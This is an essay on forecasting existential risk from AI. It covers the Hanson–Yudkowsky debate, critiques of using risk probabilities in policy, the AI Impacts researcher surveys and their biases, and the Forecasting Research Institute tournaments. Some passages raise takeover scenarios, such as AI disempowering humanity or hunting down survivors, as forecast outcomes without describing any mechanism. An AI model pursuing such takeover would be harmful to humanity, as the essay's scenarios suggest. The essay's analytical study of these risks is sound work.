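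Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as before, so his forecast was less rigid than the phrase "outside view" might suggest.

Yudkowsky made his best-known objection in a later essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He objected that people can each argue from a different class of past cases, which he called "reference class tennis". taw compared AI with failed prophecies, and Hanson compared it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that expecting things to go on much as before would be badly wrong. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled their class. He also suspected people of picking the class to suit their answer, as he did again in his reply to Kokotajlo.

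In the comments, Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was trying to end the discussion, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum and thought the important question was how well tested each side's concepts were. Freitas-Groff defends listing rival reference classes on different grounds, arguing that the list shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

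The choice of past cases can hide harm. For example, the arrival of humans is one of four increases in growth in Hanson's series, but the main cause of a mass extinction in Steinhardt's data. Both descriptions are accurate, because Hanson measures how fast the successful group grew, while Steinhardt counts what happened to other species. Growth rates alone can't settle how dangerous AI is to people, because they don't show whether people will be part of the group that grows or among those it harms.

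Hanson held the same position in 2023, writing that individual innovations and ventures had always been small compared with the world economy. He said the leaps to farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation, but large regions had grown together. He also expected the next transition to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal dangerous behaviour.

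That year a LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored some of the smaller predictions from the debate ("foom" was their word for a sudden, local explosion in an AI's abilities). It concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, partly because Yudkowsky had underrated the importance of computing power. Readers disputed the scoring. One thought the success of simple networks trained on huge amounts of computing power also counted against Hanson, because he had admired Cyc, a project to enter knowledge into a computer by hand. The scored predictions were side issues, so we would learn little about takeover even if readers agreed on a winner.

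### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further than Yudkowsky. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not rely on any current estimate of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted theory or a record of good forecasts, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

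They accept that no reference class is perfect, but think extinction from AI resembles its supposed precedents less than even unusual political events resemble theirs. They say we can't learn from animal extinctions or industrial accidents whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also have a physical theory with which to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, whereas nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

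A forecaster with a good record on elections may still be bad at predicting extinction, and scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance and a forecaster says 1%. The error worsens their Brier score by an average of about 0.01², or 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Telling with 95% confidence which is better would take around a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, or around a hundred million using the logarithmic score, another common rule.

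The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to give estimates that are too high. They suspect that people who choose to work on AI or forecasting are more worried than average. They mention that estimates could also be too low, but set that possibility aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

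Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about that risk. One of their readers pointed out that uncertainty affects arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. A government that does nothing is still acting as though the risk is too small to justify intervening.

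This is the strongest reply, because the decision still depends on the probability even if no one names it. A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter suggested starting from the decision and working out what probability would change it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth buying if the risk is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% can therefore agree to buy it. The method is less helpful when the plausible range spans the threshold, as Freitas-Groff's does here.

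Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI progress. But a good record on progress doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% extinction risk from a 0.01% one.

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war, by preparing for plausible, serious scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are. This avoids false precision, but calling a scenario plausible still requires a rough judgement of its probability.

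Another reader noted that the chance of a disaster depends on what people do to prevent it, a problem that better data wouldn't solve. A forecaster can estimate how often large asteroids would hit if nobody intervened. The same approach makes no sense for AI, because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. A forecaster who publishes a 5% chance of disaster might be assuming strong precautions or none, and a government can't tell how much its own policy would reduce the risk unless the forecaster says which.

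Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no existing estimate of AI risk should be trusted as much as an insurer's. But the conclusion that governments should therefore act as if the risk were low also depends on their view of who bears the burden of proof, which is a political principle that people can accept or reject regardless of the forecasts.

### Harms frequent enough to count

Smaller harms are easier to estimate because they have already happened many times. Incident databases collect reports of AI systems causing harm, and the number of reports per year can serve as a base rate for similar incidents in the near future.

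The number of reported incidents can rise without AI becoming more dangerous, because journalists pay more attention, more people use AI, or the editors widen their definition of an incident. The count also omits harms that victims don't notice or that companies keep private. For product defects, another of Freitas-Groff's classes, he could use the share of cars recalled or drugs withdrawn. Calculating a similar rate for AI incidents would require knowing how often people used the systems.

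Reporting distorts even the record of very large disasters. Steinhardt's wider list contains 80 wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters since the year 0, 51 of them after 1500. He thinks much of the apparent increase reflects better records, especially since the number of famines should have fallen as farming improved.

Extrapolating from small harms to extinction is also a problem because a rule that fits one range of severity can be wrong in the next. Steinhardt found that among disasters killing at least 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common. If that pattern held for smaller disasters, one that kills 0.1% of humanity would occur about every five years, but he found one roughly every 12 years. The gap in severity between AI incidents and extinction is much larger than the gaps between these disasters.

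Freitas-Groff extrapolated from the frequency of "critical" AI incidents, using several assumptions about how severe such incidents can get, but he called the fit poor. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that extrapolating from the few deaths from AI so far would give a very low chance of extinction. But those deaths involved current systems, and people fear future ones.

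## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times on when machines will outperform people at everything and how likely the outcome is to be a disaster. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran all four rounds of this Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Müller and Bostrom put similar questions to several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050.

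AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different wordings of its questions, so it can measure how much the wording changes the answers, but it can't as easily check how much the results depend on which researchers reply.

### Whom AI Impacts asked

Each round went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The later two added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that respondents from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the change should not much affect comparisons between rounds.

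| Round | Researchers invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The 1,580 are those left after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian financial news site that reported the paper's results in detail.

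AI Impacts writes to each researcher individually. It announces the survey in advance, sends several reminders and pays respondents ($50 each in 2023). In 2022, the reminders raised the response rate from 8 or 9% to about 17%. Before a round begins, test respondents take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means, and AI Impacts rewrites the unclear questions.

AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the survey short and lets AI Impacts ask about the same thing in several ways. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the answers to different versions has to come from the wording. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference.

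### Two definitions and a gap of decades

The survey uses two definitions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also concern feasibility rather than adoption, so a job would count as automatable even if every employer still hired people to do it.

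The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio.hu reports those for 2024.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts give 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues write 2060 but also describe the date as 37 years away, which is 2059 counting from 2022. The difference is probably due to rounding.

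The gap is puzzling because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task that a surgeon or a truck driver does, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet in every round, respondents put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent contradicted themselves. AI Impacts split the respondents at random, so the HLMI group can't simply have contained more optimists.

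Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

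The second difference seems more likely to matter. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, whereas it is easy to agree to "every task" without picturing one. If so, the FAOL answers may reflect more thought. Their dates may also be too late, because people who concentrate on one hard job can forget how much else would have changed by then. The survey can't show which date is nearer the truth.

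The HLMI date has moved 19 years closer since 2016, but not steadily. It barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 round, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. After the first two rounds, researchers' expectations would have looked stable from the HLMI results alone but increasingly doubtful from the FAOL results alone.

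The survey's nearer-term forecasts, of when AI will be able to do particular tasks such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website from scratch, moved much less. For the 32 tasks included in both 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. The 13-year fall in the HLMI date therefore did not come from a similar change in researchers' near-term expectations.

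### From individual answers to one date

Questions about dates also come in two versions. Half of the respondents get three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by each. The other half get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. Each respondent gets the same version throughout the survey.

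In 2023, respondents who chose the years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away on average (2040), while those who chose the probabilities put it 34 years away (2057). Someone with settled expectations would give the same forecast in either version of the question. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022.

The published date, 2047, combines answers from two halves of the respondents, who saw different wordings of the question. Combining them is reasonable when neither wording is clearly better, but the date then depends partly on the even split. The wording made a difference of 17 years, more than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift from 2022 to 2023 is still real, because both rounds combined the wordings in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 37 years in 2022.

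AI Impacts then turns each person's three points into a full forecast by fitting a gamma distribution to them. This gives a curve for the chance that HLMI has arrived, starting at zero today and rising towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve: one sets how long it takes to rise, and the other sets its shape. For example, two researchers might both give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, but the first gives it a 10% chance within 3 years and a 90% chance within 66, while the second gives it 10% within 10 years and 90% within 36. A gamma curve can fit each researcher's answers closely, with a different shape for each.

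Other answers fit less well, because a curve with two parameters can't pass through every set of three points. A gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, which misrepresents the views of anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

The last step is to average everyone's curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 10%, the average is 50%, and 2040 becomes the combined date. Two of the three think HLMI will probably come later than that. A published date of 2047 therefore doesn't mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by 2047, though news reports often imply this. Averaging also gives a confident minority some influence over the early years. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which could arise from everyone thinking it slightly possible or from a tenth of respondents being nearly certain. (Taking the middle response for each year would give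 a different curve, and statisticians disagree about which summary is better.)

The fitting matters even more for FAOL. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, usually no more than 50 years ahead, which meant 2073 in the 2023 round. The published date was 2116, so for those respondents it depends on how the fitted curve continues for more than 40 years after their last answer.

Grace and colleagues also used Hanson's method to calculate a date from how far respondents thought their own areas of AI had come. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because the same researchers' general optimism or pessimism may affect both answers.

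### The reanalysis of the 2023 answers

Tom Adamczewski revisited these choices in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast of full automation, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The original analysis gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The same survey therefore supports both "even odds by 2047" and "unlikely by 2048", depending on whether the summary includes the FAOL answers. Adamczewski advises against reducing the results to the single year by which the chance reaches 50%. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. He also recommends showing how much the middle half of respondents disagree.

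Giving two dates is better than giving a single year, which hides how spread out the forecast is. But part of the combined range's width comes from the unexplained gap between the two questions, so the range doesn't measure only how unsure researchers are about the technology. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, the range would have been narrower and earlier, even though nobody would have known more about AI.

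### What researchers said about disaster

All respondents answer a question about the long-run effect of HLMI, assuming that someone builds it. They divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, the median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Each respondent also answers one of three questions that mention extinction more directly. The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second version replaces the cause with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

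| Outcome in the 2023 round | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The figures are similar but not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than the general version, yet it received the higher median. This may be due to chance, since the shares of the two groups that answered 10% or more differed by only four percentage points. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Kahneman and Tversky found that vivid detail often has this effect.

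"Disempowerment" makes the questions much broader than extinction. It covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. AI Impacts included these because it wanted to know about any outcome that would amount to the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive. The distinction matters because Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction and for loss of control were very far apart. The answers don't show how respondents divided their probability between the two. Grace suspects that literal extinction received the smaller part, since some respondents wrote in other risks and researchers often tell her they worry more about those. Headlines that report the result as the "risk of extinction" are therefore wrong.

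Portfolio.hu reports that in 2024 the mean answer to the general version was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in 14 months, from 5% to 10%, but opinion changed less than this suggests. The mean for the same question was 16.2% in 2023. Across the three versions used in 2023, about 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 51% a year later. Few people choose numbers between 5% and 10%, so the median jumped from one to the other when that share passed half.

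In 2023, 68% of respondents still thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those asked, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. These answers are compatible, because someone can think that most public fears are confused and still see a 5% chance of disaster for other reasons.

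The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Many more, 72%, supported more research on AI safety, up from 49% in 2016. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted, but the two results don't establish a trend, because the newer question was about the most advanced AI and the AI Impacts question was about the whole field.

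### Does 5% mean 5%?

Few people have practice in giving small probabilities. Someone who thinks a disaster is extremely unlikely might type 5% when their answer after careful thought would be 0.01%. Karger and colleagues (2023) found evidence of a similar problem. When they gave some people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of almost a million.

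Grace answers this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), which defends the survey's methods. She writes that a researcher who wanted to give a tiny number as a whole percentage would naturally enter 0% or 1%, but many respondents gave 10% or far more, which nobody would use to mean almost nothing. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the others. She also points out that nobody else has reported such a large effect.

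Her reply makes it unlikely that many respondents meant a tiny number and mistyped it, but they may have had no firm number in mind and taken one from the question's format. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. Until someone does that with AI researchers, the 5% and 10% medians are better read as "too likely to ignore" than as measurements precise enough to distinguish 5% from 2%.

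In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the long-run effects of HLMI, using a changed definition of the term, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Neither survey is directly comparable with those by AI Impacts, but both found concern among a substantial number of researchers whom AI Impacts had not recruited.

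### Would the other 90% have answered differently?

The most common objection to the series is non-response bias. About 90% of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply, and if they are less worried than those who did, the published figures are too high. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the third round, argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey.

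Surveys can go badly wrong when their subject attracts the respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but most of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

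AI Impacts tries to prevent this by keeping its invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People could still guess more from the organisers' names or from links to earlier rounds. Grace writes that varying the logos and affiliations had no consistent effect on response rates in 2022, though she admits this was not a careful experiment.

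Few people who started the 2023 survey gave up. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. This implies that around 500 people looked and left, and that more than 16,000 never looked, so questions about extinction can't have put them off.

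This makes one kind of bias unlikely, but researchers who think AI will change the world may still find a survey about its future more appealing than those who think the subject is overblown do, even if the invitation doesn't mention danger.

Grace's best evidence on this point comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% called the subject a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because they feel strongly about it.

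The check shows that researchers who are strongly worried about AI don't account for the 5% median. It is less informative about the researchers who didn't respond, because it compares only people who chose to take part. Someone indifferent to the social effects of AI can still respond because they need the $50 or expect AI to do well, and those who didn't respond may differ from them in ways that no question measured. Comparing medians can also miss differences between groups. Two groups can both have a median of 5% even if 47% of one and 30% of the other answer 10% or more.

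It is possible to work out how much bias would be needed to change the results. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer the 2024 survey as everyone else. If p is their true share of those invited, their share of the replies is

2p / (2p + (1 − p)) = 0.51

which gives p = 0.51 / 1.49, or about 34%. In a group of 1,000 invited researchers, 342 would put the risk at 10% or more and 658 would put it lower. With response rates of about 15% and 7.5%, they would send back 51 and 49 replies, close to what AI Impacts received.

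The table repeats the calculation for other differences in response rates.

| Response rate of those who put the risk at 10% or more, relative to the rest | Their true share of those invited |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 68% |
| Equal | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| Twice | 34% |
| Three times | 26% |
| Five times | 17% |

Nobody knows which row is right. AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied in 2023 and found that most groups had answered at similar rates. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more alarming. These differences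 in response rate are all smaller than twofold, though opinions about AI could affect participation more than gender or education does.

Any plausible amount of response bias would therefore still leave a large minority of researchers worried. For the true figure to be 10% rather than 51%, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to answer as their colleagues. Claims about what *most* researchers think are much less secure. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true figure would be about 50%, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 41%.

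Grace suggests offering some researchers much more than $50 as a better test of non-response bias. If the extra money persuaded people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation, their answers would show whether the usual non-respondents think differently. This would be more informative than sending more invitations and getting the same response rate, because a larger sample reduces random error but not non-response bias.

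### Why another large survey found so little concern

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked an open question about their main concern. Only about 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.hu's account of the 2024 round.

The two surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asks how probable a disaster is, and a researcher can answer 10% while rarely thinking about it. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name what concerned them most, so each respondent's worries competed with one another. For example, a researcher who is sure that AI will spread false information, and thinks it has a 10% chance of disempowering humanity, might well name false information. That researcher would count towards AI Impacts' 51% but not towards the 3%. Respondents to an open question may also not think of extinction unless the question mentions it.

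AI Impacts' respondents put the risks in the same order when they rated a list of possible problems. In 2024, 83% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. These are far above 3% because respondents could express concern about as many items as they liked.

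The 3% therefore doesn't show that researchers consider extinction impossible, and the 51% doesn't show that it is their greatest worry. Grace adds that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, but a lower response rate leaves more room for bias. Better sampling might change both percentages, but the questions would still differ.

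### Researchers who no longer publish

None of these surveys samples every kind of expert. Inviting people who publish at AI conferences is more transparent than choosing experts by reputation, but it selects people who have made AI their career. Sarma and colleagues warn that this may over-represent people optimistic about what the field can achieve.

The 2024 paper acknowledges that its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. Some of their staff have seen unreleased systems and internal results that academic researchers haven't, so they might give earlier dates. They also have money and careers at stake, which could affect their estimates of both progress and risk.

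In 2023, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. That is somewhat reassuring about the sample, but "industry" includes many companies that use AI without building the most advanced models. If the leading companies continue to publish less, later surveys will include even fewer of their researchers unless AI Impacts finds another way to invite them.

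## The 2022 tournament between experts and skilled forecasters

The AI Impacts surveys collect each researcher's answers once, and nobody challenges them. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, instead paid 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity, argue with one another and revise their answers. This Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their last revisions by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

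### How the tournament worked

The questions covered AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and 15 in long-run risks generally, and the rest worked on one of the other threats. They were not a random sample of their fields. The institute recruited them from universities, companies and think tanks, and through blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

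The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and payment of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

Participants first forecast alone, then debated the questions in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The merged teams debated the questions again, and everyone submitted new individual forecasts.

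The institute could score short-term forecasts against what happened. It also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. For dates after 2030 it needed another kind of reward, because nobody would know the outcomes for years and the institute could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the fact.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

The institute used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* for such questions. The method splits forecasters with good records into two independent teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and forecast well should expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best guess about that median is also their best guess about the question.

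Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. They could win by all answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects it to lead to the same answer, they can win only by doing the modelling too.

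In an experiment, researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary scoring against outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than people with neither incentive. This shows that the method can motivate people to forecast carefully, but the experiment needed questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

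The method has known weaknesses. Forecasters who think the other team is too optimistic can earn more by predicting its mistake than by answering honestly. They can also earn more by ignoring an obscure article they have read if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

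The tournament used a variation of reciprocal scoring in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended only on the predictions about other people, so it gave participants no reason to misreport their own beliefs, but it also did not reward them for getting those beliefs right. The method's assumption that careful work leads everyone to the same answer also failed, because the two groups still disagreed after months of work.

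### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction as AI killing everyone or reducing the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the median probabilities.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
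| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The expert figures come only from the roughly 30 AI specialists among the 80 experts.

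Neither definition covers a future in which AI takes control but most people survive, so the figures can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts answers, which included disempowerment. The format of the question may also have affected the answers. The institute tried the "1 in X" wording only on members of the public, so nobody knows how far it would have lowered these medians.

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the tournament in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suggests this may be because an AI could hunt down survivors.

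When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters estimated that its risk was low.

People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to estimate lower risk. The median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another as well as skill.

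### Why months of argument changed so little

Much of the argument was about whether an AI could kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, and either group alone would keep the population above 5,000. The team argued that an AI would have little reason to search for them. People who were more worried replied that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody had thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal.

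Sceptical participants saw decades of failed promises in the history of AI, while worried participants pointed out that recent progress had been faster than experts predicted. The evidence available in 2022 could support either reading.

Disagreement about when AGI would arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median was 1%, while the same people's median for AI extinction without assuming AGI was 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI therefore reduced the ratio between the groups' medians from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

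The format made persuasion harder. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, as saying that participants had to spread their attention over too many questions. The tournament had 59, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. When one person doubted that AI could understand causality, he made progress by pointing them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but he suspected that this person had other doubts that the two of them never got round to discussing.

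McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Another participant, sceptical about AI risk, complained that most of the people he met who were worried about it understood machine learning only superficially. Others recalled that people were tired by the time the teams merged, and that written comments were a poor way to explore complicated assumptions. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

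Alexander thought that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months, partly spent on other subjects, was too little time to absorb them. If he was right, people who concentrated on AI and had more time to understand each other should have come closer to agreeing.

### The follow-up study of sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute gave 22 people eight weeks to discuss only AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They asked the participants about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material, exchanged comments and talked on video calls.

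The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. These changes were small, and not all due to persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

By the end, members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of the gap. However, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

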